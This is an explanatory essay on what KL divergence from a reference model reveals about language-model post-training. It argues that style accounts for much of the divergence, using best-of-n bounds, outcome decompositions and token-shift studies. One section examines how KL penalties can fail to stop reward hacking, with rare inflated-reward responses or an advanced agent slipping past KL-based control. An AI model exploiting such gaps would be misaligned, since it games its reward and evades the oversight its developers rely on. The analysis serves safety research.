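# When a language model's divergence from its reference model reflects style rather than goal pursuit

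## What does divergence from a reference model measure?

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems, which changes those probabilities. Researchers usually measure the size of the change as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model they started with. Changes in the layout, length, tone or variety of the model's output can make this value large, even though researchers often read a large value as a sign of strong optimization. A large value is weaker evidence about the model's goals when more of the divergence comes from such changes.

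### From base model to reference model

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A sampler draws one token and appends it to the text, and the calculation starts again. The probability of a whole response $y$ with $T$ tokens is therefore a product:

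$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A *policy* is a model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions.

A *base model* has been trained only to predict the next token. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares a base model with a further-trained model on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in an internet gambling law and some facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. If the *outcome* of interest is whether the response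 names the right president, both succeed, and most of the difference between them is *style*, meaning features of wording, layout, length and manner that can vary while the outcome stays the same.

*Post-training* is all the training a model receives after pre-training, and Lambert divides it into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference tuning uses judgments about which of two responses is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model to predict those judgments and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the model's answer is right. Lambert describes SFT as mainly teaching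 format and basic instruction following, preference tuning as mostly changing style, and RLVR as improving performance on tasks where a program can check the result. This is a practitioner's summary rather than a measurement, but it suggests that the stages change a model for different reasons.

The amount of data used at each training stage has changed over the years. Lambert's *Training Overview* estimates that OpenAI's InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT and about 100,000 prompts each for the reward model and reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and only 10,000 prompts for RLVR. DeepSeek R1 then made large-scale RLVR the centre of the process, and several 2026 recipes train a set of specialist models and merge their skills into a single student model.

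With so many stages, "the model it started from" could mean several models. The *reference model* is the one a researcher chooses to measure against. According to Lambert's *Regularization*, it is most often the instruction-tuned model, though it can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. When a developer applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model, the base model can be the reference. Divergence from the base model includes everything SFT changed, including most of the shift from rambling web text to tidy answers, while divergence from the SFT model leaves those changes out.

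### The divergence for a token and for a response

Suppose a response can open with only two tokens, "Sure" and "The". The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. For each token, take the natural logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference's: $\ln(0.9/0.2)=1.504$ for "Sure" and $\ln(0.1/0.8)=-2.079$ for "The". Then average the two, weighting each by how often the policy produces it:

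$$0.9\times 1.504+0.1\times(-2.079)=1.146$$

That average is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference. In general,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

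The order of the two models matters, although practitioners often say "KL distance". Swapping them in the example gives 1.363 nats. With the policy first, the average is over the policy's own outputs, so the value is high when the policy often produces text that is rare under the reference. Text that the policy has stopped producing adds almost nothing. With the reference first, the value is high when the policy rarely produces text that the reference often produces. Lambert reports work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which this second version tracked how much a model forgot of its earlier tasks, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. Lambert also points out in *Q&A 2* that KL breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Researchers therefore can't treat the sum of the divergences from successive training stages as the total divergence, or even as an upper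 limit on it.

A whole response works in the same way as a single token. Because its probability is a product over tokens, the logarithm turns the ratio into a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Now average over responses from the policy. At each position, hold the earlier tokens fixed and average over the possible next tokens first. That inner average is a one-token KL divergence like the one for "Sure" and "The". The response total is the expected sum of these token-level terms:

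$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The marker that ends a response counts as a token here, so the decision to stop contributes its own term to the divergence. The policy always generates the earlier tokens, so the two models can be compared on text the reference would almost never have written. Since no token-level term is negative, small differences add up. An average of 0.02 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 500 tokens, so a reader needs to know whether a paper reports divergence per token or per response.

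Researchers can't compute the total divergence over a response exactly for two neural language models, because the sum runs over every possible string, so they estimate it from samples. They sample a response from the policy, add up the log-probabilities each model assigns to the response's tokens, and subtract the reference model's sum from the policy's. They then average this difference over many responses and prompts.

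This estimate is unbiased but noisy. In the example above, each draw of "The" contributes −2.079, so a small batch can give a negative estimate even though the true divergence is never negative. Many training libraries use a variant by John Schulman that never falls below zero. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) shows that the variance of this variant can be unbounded. It proposes keeping the sampled prefixes but computing the one-token divergence at each position exactly, over the full vocabulary. This estimate is also unbiased, and its variance is never higher than that of the plain method. In the paper's test, on a GPT-2 model before and after fine-tuning toward positive film reviews, it was the most stable of the methods compared.

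### Entropy is a different quantity

*Entropy* measures how spread out a policy's outputs are:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

The policy's entropy is zero when it always gives the same output. *Cross-entropy* replaces the probability inside the logarithm with the reference's, $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and measures how improbable the policy's outputs are, on average, under the reference. Subtracting entropy from cross-entropy gives the KL divergence. Lambert explains this identity in *Course Prereqs* in terms of codes. Cross-entropy is the average length of the policy's outputs when encoded with a code built for the reference, entropy is the average length with the best possible code, and KL is the extra length.

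$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-H(\pi)$$

In the example, the cross-entropy is 1.471 nats and the entropy is 0.325, so the divergence is the difference, 1.146. A fall in entropy therefore raises the divergence if the cross-entropy stays the same, but the cross-entropy can change too. A policy that gives "The" 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1 has the same entropy of 0.325 but is only 0.037 nats from the reference, because it more strongly favors the token that was already likely. A policy that gives "Sure" 0.8 and "The" 0.2 has the same entropy as the reference, so it has lost no variety, but it is 0.832 nats away.

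### Why divergence came to stand for optimization

The link between KL and optimization began as a piece of engineering. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a policy that training pushes too far toward high scores can end up producing repeated text, switches of language or well-laid-out reasoning with badly wrong answers. To hold the policy back, developers subtract a penalty and maximize

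$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The policy that maximizes this expression has a known form:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Two responses with equal reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference. In this ideal case, reward accounts for all of the model's divergence from the reference, and lowering $\beta$ increases both reward and KL. Actual training runs only approximate this ideal.

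The idea that a training run has a limited amount of KL to use goes back to the first RLHF work on language models. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes how that project set a target KL and adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach it, so that different runs would end at the same KL. More recently, the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 had no KL penalty to a reference model in their reinforcement learning, and many RLVR recipes also omit it. Developers still monitor KL. In one public run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with $\beta$ at zero, the reward climbed while the KL rose and then fluctuated, a pattern Lambert considers healthy. A very large KL usually indicates a bug or a broken model.

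The cleanest case for reading KL as strength of selection comes from *best-of-n sampling*: draw $n$ responses from the reference model, score them all and keep the best. Nothing happens here except selection, and $n$ says how much of it there is. The divergence follows from $n$ alone if no two responses tie and no single response is likely. Rank every possible response by score and let $u$ be the share of the reference's outputs that score lower. For one random draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws its density is $nu^{n-1}$, and so

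$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n=16$ this is $2.773-0.938$, or about 1.8 nats. For $n=60{,}000$ it is $11.002-1.000$, or about 10 nats. At large $n$, each extra nat requires multiplying the number of drafts by $e$, about 2.7.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses KL to measure the amount of optimization. Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimized against the smaller models, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. The true score, given by the large model, rose and then fell as KL grew. For best-of-n, it followed a simple curve in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. They fitted the curve on data up to $n=1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the result at $n=60{,}000$. Within one method, then,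 KL tracked the amount of optimization, but Gao and colleagues warned against using it to compare different methods.

Even for best-of-n, the formula often gives only an upper bound on the divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the true divergence can be lower, and gives an example with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As $n$ grows, the procedure returns the better output almost every time, so the divergence levels off at $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.8 nats at $n=16$ and keeps rising. The same $\log 2$ limit applies to a pass-or-fail checker that half of a model's responses pass, because drawing more responses changes almost nothing once nearly every batch contains a pass.

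Beirami and colleagues also bound the error. If no single response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overshoots by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With $n=16$ and no response more likely than one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats, so the formula is accurate for long, varied answers but poor for short or predictable ones. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that the formula is exact when every response has its own score and the scores follow a continuous, strictly increasing distribution. A real model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit cannot meet these conditions.

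### Selection by training and pursuit by the policy

A small KL divergence from the reference model rules out a large gain on any bounded reward, but a large divergence does not imply a large gain. For a reward between 0 and $R$, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard inequality to show that a policy's average reward can exceed the reference's by at most $R\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A policy within 0.02 nats of its reference can therefore gain at most a tenth of the reward's range. At 2 nats or more, the bound is at least as large as the whole range, so it excludes nothing.

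Even if training selected strongly, the model may not pursue anything, and the inference from one to the other often goes unnoticed. Lambert's course notes define the aim of reinforcement learning as choosing the policy's parameters to maximize expected reward. The training algorithm does this choosing. The resulting network computes next-token probabilities, and it may or may not do so by predicting where a sentence will lead and favouring tokens that lead toward a particular outcome.

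In best-of-n sampling, a scorer selects among drafts written by an unchanged model. Developers sometimes fine-tune a model to imitate the winning drafts, as Meta did for Llama 2. If the imitation were perfect, the new policy would have the same distribution as the best-of-n procedure, and therefore the same KL divergence from the reference model, even though it had learned only to copy. A policy that chose its words by forecasting the score could have that distribution too. KL divergence depends only on the distributions of the policy and the reference model, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

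When a trained model has a large divergence, it is still unclear whether training selected strongly for some outcome, as the best-of-n scale would suggest. If it did, it is also unclear whether the policy itself chooses text to bring about that outcome.

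## How can a policy move far from its reference without selecting for an outcome?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on examples that all open with the same greeting. The model learns to open every response that way, so its divergence from the reference model rises even though the training never compared the outcomes of different responses. *Outcome-directed selection*, such as best-of-n sampling, makes responses more likely because of their outcomes. Both kinds of change add to the total divergence. Some algebra shows how much of that total a change in outcomes can account for.

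### Splitting the divergence by outcome

Let $O$ be an outcome that depends only on the response, such as a checker's verdict of right or wrong. The probability of a response $y$ with outcome $o$ is the probability of that outcome times the probability of $y$ among all responses that share it:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(o\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,o)$$

The reference model's probabilities factor in the same way. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models is therefore a sum of two logarithms, one for the outcome and one for the response given the outcome. Averaging over the policy's responses gives

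$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_O\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref},O})}_{\text{outcome KL}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_O}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,o)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,o)\big)\Big]}_{\text{within-outcome KL}}$$

where $\pi_O$ is the policy's distribution over outcomes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this split for right and wrong answers, with the reference model first in the divergence. The algebra is the same with the policy first, except that the policy's success rate, instead of the reference's, weights the second term.

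Neither term can be negative, so the outcome KL cannot exceed the KL of the text. This is a case of the data processing inequality, under which applying the same rule to samples from two distributions never makes the distributions easier to tell apart. The rule can involve chance, so the inequality also covers a human reader whose reaction to the same text varies. Mroueh uses the inequality to prove the upper limit on the divergence of best-of-n.

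An invented example shows how lopsided the split can be. A reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and training raises this to 90%. The outcome KL is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8}\approx 1.15\text{ nats}$$

If the divergence measured over the whole response is 30 nats, the other 28.85 nats (about 96%) come from how the policy writes its right and wrong answers.

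The gain in accuracy did not require those 28.85 nats. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* derives the optimal policy when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the developer penalizes the full KL. Since responses with equal reward keep their relative odds, only the success rate changes. If $q$ is the reference's success rate and $\beta$ is the coefficient on the KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds of success, $q/(1-q)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$. Going from 20% to 90% multiplies the odds by 36, which happens at $\beta\approx 0.28$, and the total KL is just the 1.15 nats of outcome KL.

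Best-of-n sampling with n = 10 gives a similar result. It draws ten responses from the reference and returns a random one that passes the check, or a random failure if none passes. At least one passes 89% of the time, and the divergence from the reference is about 1.12 nats. Someone who used the best-of-n formula to interpret the trained policy's 30 nats would infer selection from about 29 trillion drafts rather than ten.

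### What the within-outcome term can hide

Not all of the 28.85 nats should be counted as style. Suppose the reference usually states an answer at once, while the trained policy works through the problem first and is right more often because of it. The checker grades only the final answer, so most of the change in the working falls in the within-outcome term, even though the working produces the right answers.

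*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) applies the same chain rule to a different split, between a model's reasoning text and the answer that follows. The total KL is then the KL of the reasoning plus the average KL of the answer given the reasoning. If the policy and the reference have the same distribution over answers given the same reasoning, the second term is zero and all the divergence is in the reasoning. The within-outcome KL is therefore only an upper limit on what style can add beyond the change in outcomes, because it doesn't separate changes in reasoning from changes in headings and greetings.

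Changing the relative probabilities of responses with the same outcome can also affect what a model can do later. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* trained small Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on open-ended chat. The chat stage included a penalty for changing the relative probabilities of correct mathematical answers. Scores are scaled so that 100 is the mathematics score before chat training and 0 is the score after chat training with no penalty. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 75.1 with the full penalty and 3.9 without the part that anchors the model to the reference's correct answers. Adding an incentive to keep the overall share of correct answers from falling did not consistently help across three model sizes. In this setting, forgetting seems to have come more from shifts in probability among correct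 answers than from a direct drop in their overall share.

A small outcome KL doesn't always mean weak selection. If the reference succeeds with probability $q$, training toward success can raise the outcome KL to at most $\ln(1/q)$, which is the value for a policy that always succeeds. This maximum is 0.11 nats if the reference succeeds 90% of the time, 1.61 nats if it succeeds 20% of the time, and 13.8 nats if it succeeds once in a million attempts. Outcome KL is therefore most informative on hard tasks, where strong selection can produce a large value.

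Averaging success rates over many prompts can also understate the outcome KL. Suppose the reference succeeds 39% of the time on one prompt and 1% on another, and the policy succeeds 90% of the time on both. The average success rate rises from 20% to 90%, which again gives an outcome KL of 1.15 nats. Calculated separately for each prompt, the KLs are 0.57 and 3.82 nats, which average 2.20. Because KL is convex, an outcome KL calculated from a benchmark's headline accuracy is only a lower bound on the per-prompt average.

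The split also depends on which outcome the researcher picks. If training rewarded flattery, the checker's verdict might barely change, and almost all of the divergence would fall in the within-outcome term. If the researcher chose flattery as the outcome instead, the same divergence could look like strong selection. A finer outcome, such as a score out of 100, never has a smaller outcome KL than a pass/fail result derived from it. If the outcome is the exact text, all of the divergence is outcome KL. A low outcome KL for correctness is evidence against strong selection for correctness, but it is little evidence about selection for anything else.

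### The price of a convention

The fixed greeting makes it possible to calculate the cost of a habit exactly. Say the reference model uses a certain opening once in 10,000 responses. The new policy always uses it, and then continues just as the reference would after the same words. Only the opening contributes to the divergence:

$$\ln\frac{1}{1/10{,}000}=\ln 10{,}000\approx 9.2\text{ nats}$$

By the best-of-$n$ formula, selection reaches 9.2 nats when $n$ is about 27,000. The best of 27,000 drafts outscores, on average, more than 99.99% of the reference's responses. If the fixed opening is unrelated to the quality of what follows, the policy with that opening gives answers no better than the reference's, and its outcome KL is zero.

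A habit can add a lot of divergence even if the policy doesn't always follow it. Using the opening in 90% of responses, while leaving the relative odds of all other openings unchanged, adds about 8.0 nats. Combining conventions adds more. If the policy always uses the opening, a layout that the reference would use one time in 20 after that opening, and a closing line that the reference would then use one time in 100, the total is 16.8 nats. That corresponds to best-of-n with about 54 million drafts.

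How much divergence a convention adds depends on how rare it was under the reference, not on how hard it is to learn or how much it matters. A base model trained on web pages gives low probability to many openings that are routine in a chat assistant. If the reference has already learned such an opening in supervised fine-tuning, using it adds no divergence.

### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n at the same reward

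Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the true score and to reach the point where further optimization lowered it. Doubling the number of drafts that best-of-n chooses from adds at most 0.69 nats to its divergence. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps about quadrupled it.

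"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns against comparing methods by KL, because some changes to a policy have no bearing on reward. These changes raise KL without improving either the score used in training or the true score. Conversely, a very small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially while raising KL only slightly. When the true score is plotted against the training score instead of KL, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning look much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaks at a higher true score.

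The split by outcome makes their explanation precise. If the outcome is the reward model's score, two methods that produce the same distribution of scores have equal outcome KLs, so any difference in their total divergence must come from which responses they produce at each score.

Theory also supports using best-of-n as a benchmark for how little KL a given reward requires. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which is the reference model reweighted by reward, also earns the most reward for any given KL budget. Any other policy that stays within the budget and earns almost as much must be close to it in KL. The paper also shows that best-of-n approaches this optimal policy for long responses if the model draws every token independently and the reward is a sum over tokens. Real language models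 satisfy neither assumption. Still, the result fits what Gao and colleagues observed, and it suggests that much of the additional KL in their reinforcement learning runs earned no reward.

Gao and colleagues also added a KL penalty. It let the policy reach a higher training score at the same KL, as one would expect if the penalty discourages changes that don't raise that score. The true score at a given KL did not measurably improve, though they warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

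### Similar accuracy at different divergences

A newer comparison is between Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and evolution strategies (ES), two ways of training on the same tasks. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, samples several responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. At each step, ES makes many copies of the model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, scores the copies on the task, and moves the original weights toward those of the copies that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) found ES competitive with reinforcement learning on standard mathematics benchmarks.

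In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) asked whether ES and GRPO had changed the model in the same way when they reached equal accuracy. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with no KL penalty. When they trained on Countdown alone, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 75.1% with 100 steps of ES and to 74.5% with GRPO. They also trained on four tasks in sequence, starting with Countdown, with three random seeds. The averages after Countdown were as follows, with KL measured from the original model:

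| Test | ES accuracy, before and after | ES KL | GRPO accuracy, before and after | GRPO KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.8% → 74.5% | 0.206 | 17.2% → 69.2% | 0.376 |
| Mathematics | 61.4% → 65.2% | 0.062 | 66.2% → 67.3% | 0.052 |
| Chemistry | 63.8% → 64.4% | 0.132 | 62.8% → 60.6% | 0.040 |
| BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | 84.0% → 83.4% | 0.133 | 85.2% → 85.5% | 0.049 |

On Countdown, GRPO moved the policy almost twice as far as ES (a KL of 0.376 against 0.206) and did not reach higher accuracy. These figures are probably averages per token, because each rise in accuracy implies an outcome KL of about 0.66 nats, and by the data processing inequality the KL of a whole response can't be smaller than that. This inference is approximate, since the accuracy tests took the most likely token at every step instead of sampling.

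On the other tests, ES usually moved the model further than GRPO did. The ES model's divergence on BoolQ was 0.133, although its accuracy fell by only about half a point. After training on the three remaining tasks, its divergence on Countdown had grown to 0.551 and its accuracy had dropped to 64.9%. The GRPO model diverged less, at 0.435, and was more accurate, at 70.5%.

Hoy and colleagues trace the wider drift under ES to the random noise. Most directions in a large network's weights have little effect on the task's reward, so nothing pulls the weights back along them and the noise accumulates as a random walk. With $\alpha$ as the step size, $T$ the number of steps, $d$ the number of weights and $N$ the number of noisy copies, the expected squared distance is

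$$\frac{\alpha^2Td}{N}$$

For their settings this gives a distance of about 87. The measured distance after Countdown training was 87.28, compared with 1.00 for GRPO. A model's weights can therefore change a lot even when almost none of the change is selected by reward. But distance in weights is a different quantity from KL, and on Countdown the method with the larger change in weights had the smaller KL.

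The gap in divergence between ES and GRPO on Countdown may depend on the model. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they reached 37.4% and 37.8% accuracy with almost equal divergences of 0.069 and 0.072. The chemistry results for Qwen also varied widely between seeds. The comparison shows that the methods can reach similar accuracy with different divergences, but it doesn't establish a fixed ratio between those divergences.

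*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared evolutionary strategies (ES) with a version of GRPO that included a KL penalty. During ES training, the divergence kept rising, and accuracy on an earlier task fell with it. Under GRPO, the divergence had no clear association with the number of steps or with accuracy on the earlier task. The same KL value can therefore accompany forgetting under one method and stable performance under another.

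### Does limiting change in text limit change in outcomes?

The within-outcome term can make a divergence large while outcomes stay the same. Developers who use a KL penalty for safety worry about the opposite case, where outcomes might change for the worse while the text stays close to the reference. The forum post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* explores this case with a thought experiment about an "outcome pump", a device that makes a requested outcome happen by whatever route is available. Its owner asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, and it gets her out by blowing the building up.

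The post suggests that language models may be less prone to such solutions because of how developers train them. Over several decades, reinforcement learning methods came to limit how much each update changes the probabilities of actions. A model trained this way shifts probability toward actions that have already worked, so it should rarely produce a drastic plan it has never tried. The post concedes that limiting the change in actions only approximates the ideal, which would be to limit the change in outcomes. A commenter is more doubtful and thinks the KL penalty mainly keeps sentences sounding natural. The commenter argues that a model could still write long, fluent paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking, where the model gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

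The inequality from the start of this section supports part of the post's argument, because a limit on the KL of the full response also limits the KL of any outcome that follows from it. But the limit is often too loose to offer much protection. A total of 10 nats is enough to make an outcome certain when it used to happen once in 10,000 responses. The opening in the earlier example used the same amount, and the calculation is the same whether the rare event is a greeting or a disaster. Even a total of 0.02 nats would let a one-in-10,000 outcome rise to about 0.6%, roughly sixty times its original rate.

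Long tasks widen this gap, because one decision among hundreds can determine the result. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) notes that a small change in action probabilities in a single situation can make a bad situation much more likely later. In its experiments, which included controlling blood glucose, penalizing changes in how often the policy reached each situation and took each action there worked consistently better than penalizing changes in its action probabilities. The better-performing penalty is close to the limit on outcomes that the forum post called for.

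Reward errors can weaken a KL penalty too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the penalty doesn't solve the problem of reward errors when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare responses receive enormously inflated scores. For example, raising one response's probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand adds only about 0.02 nats to the KL divergence. If the reward model mistakenly gives that response a score of a million, the average reward rises by 1,000. The bound on reward gains from small divergences assumes a bounded reward, so it does not rule this out.

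In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a reference model that predicts what a trusted person would do. They prove that limiting KL divergence from such a model can fail to control an advanced agent. When the model's prediction is uncertain, it has to leave some probability on many actions, including ones the person would never take, so an agent can take those actions with little KL divergence. They judged the language models of 2024 too weak to show the failure in full, but a fine-tuning experiment gave them some evidence that it could matter in practice. They propose replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

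## Which words carry the difference between a base model and a chat model?

The 9.2-nat greeting was an invented example. Researchers find out which words real post-training makes more likely by running a chat model and its base model over the same text and comparing their predictions token by token. Many of the words on which the two differ, such as greetings, connectives and list markers, look stylistic, but some of them change the answer that follows.

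### Finding the shifted tokens

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, made this comparison in three steps:

1. Give the chat model a prompt and let it write a whole response, taking its most likely token each time.
2. At every position, give the base model the same prompt and the chat model's response up to that point.
3. Sort the vocabulary by the base model's probabilities and note the rank of the token that the chat model chose.

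A position is unshifted if the chat model's chosen token ranks first under the base model, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower. As in the token-by-token KL calculation, both models continue the same text at each position, so an early difference between them doesn't distort later comparisons.

Lin and colleagues compared three pairs of base and tuned models on 1,000 prompts. For Llama-2-7b and its chat version, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. The other pairs were Llama-2 with Vicuna and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct, whose tuned models were trained only with SFT. They reported that 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted in all three pairs, although the figures for the first pair imply 7.8%. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same method to mathematics and found that SFT shifted more tokens than reinforcement learning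 did, many of them related to formatting.

In one response about the Chihuahua, the breed's name, weight and length all fell at unshifted positions. The base model could give the same answer once the text began "Thank you for asking! The". The shifted tokens included "Thank", "Hello", the "Here" and "1" that introduce lists, connectives such as "However" and "Instead", and the first token of a closing "Remember". Words of apology and refusal were also common among them. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, while the knowledge in its answers comes from pre-training. This is a version of the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which the earlier LIMA project proposed after getting good results from SFT on only 1,000 examples.

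### Why the difference fades after the opening

Lin and colleagues also measured the KL divergence at each position and found that it fell as the response went on. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's chosen token ranked, on average, within the base model's top five. Near the end, the base model gave the chosen token a probability close to 1.

A simplified model explains the fall. A base model has learned from many kinds of document, and a bare question might come from a forum thread, an exam paper or a list of further questions. Each new word is evidence about which kind of document this is. Let $\pi_A$ be the base model's distribution over responses in the manner of an assistant, $\pi_B$ its distribution over everything else, and $w$ the weight it gives to the first kind:

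$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)=w\,\pi_A(y\mid x)+(1-w)\,\pi_B(y\mid x)$$

Now suppose post-training only selects the assistant's manner, so that the policy is exactly $\pi_A$. The reference then gives every response at least $w$ times the probability that the policy gives it, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

If $w$ is 1%, the total is at most 4.6 nats, whether the response has 50 tokens or 5,000. Most of that can come from the opening. Suppose a polite opening has a probability of 0.5 in assistant-like responses and 0.0005 in other responses. After that opening, the base model's weight on the assistant's manner rises from 1% to 91%, so the rest of the response can add at most 0.09 nats.

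A real chat model is not an exact component of its base model, so its divergence can keep growing. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are even further from being one. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a base model and an instruction-tuned model of 1.5 billion parameters, counting a mismatch wherever the most likely tokens differed. Over the course of a response, the mismatch rate fell to about 0.2, then climbed back to about 0.3. Between an instruction-tuned model and a base model, it fell and stayed low.

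The common mismatches were words such as "wait", "perhaps", "let" and "alternatively", and they clustered at the start of sentences. The mismatch rate fell from about 0.4 to 0.15 within the first several tokens of a sentence. Model size doesn't seem to explain this, because a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on similar data matched the large one closely throughout. For these models, the difference returns with each new sentence, so a single styled opening isn't enough to make the two sets of predictions match.

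### Uncertain positions, and why ranks are not nats

The base model's probabilities help predict where a chat model will differ from it. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) compared Llama-2-70b with its chat version on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Where the base model gave its top token a probability below 0.1, the two models' top tokens differed more than 90% of the time. Positions where that probability was below 0.5 made up 11% of the text but included over 80% of the positions where the top tokens differed.

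These counts don't show how much of the KL divergence comes from the shifted positions. Suppose both models rank "The" first, but the base model gives it a probability of 0.4 and the chat model 0.99. The position counts as unshifted, yet it contributes at least 0.86 nats. At another position, the base model gives its fourth choice a probability of 0.15. The chat model raises this to 0.30, making the token its top choice, and keeps the other tokens' relative odds the same. This position counts as shifted but contributes only 0.07 nats.

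Small differences at unshifted positions can also add up. In a 500-token response with roughly the proportions that Lin and colleagues found, about 390 positions would be unshifted and 30 shifted. An average of 0.05 nats at the unshifted positions would then contribute about 19.5 nats, as much as an average of 0.65 nats at the shifted ones. Lin and colleagues' KL curve doesn't show how much each group contributes, because it gives averages by position in the response and follows only the chat model's most likely response instead of a sample of its responses.

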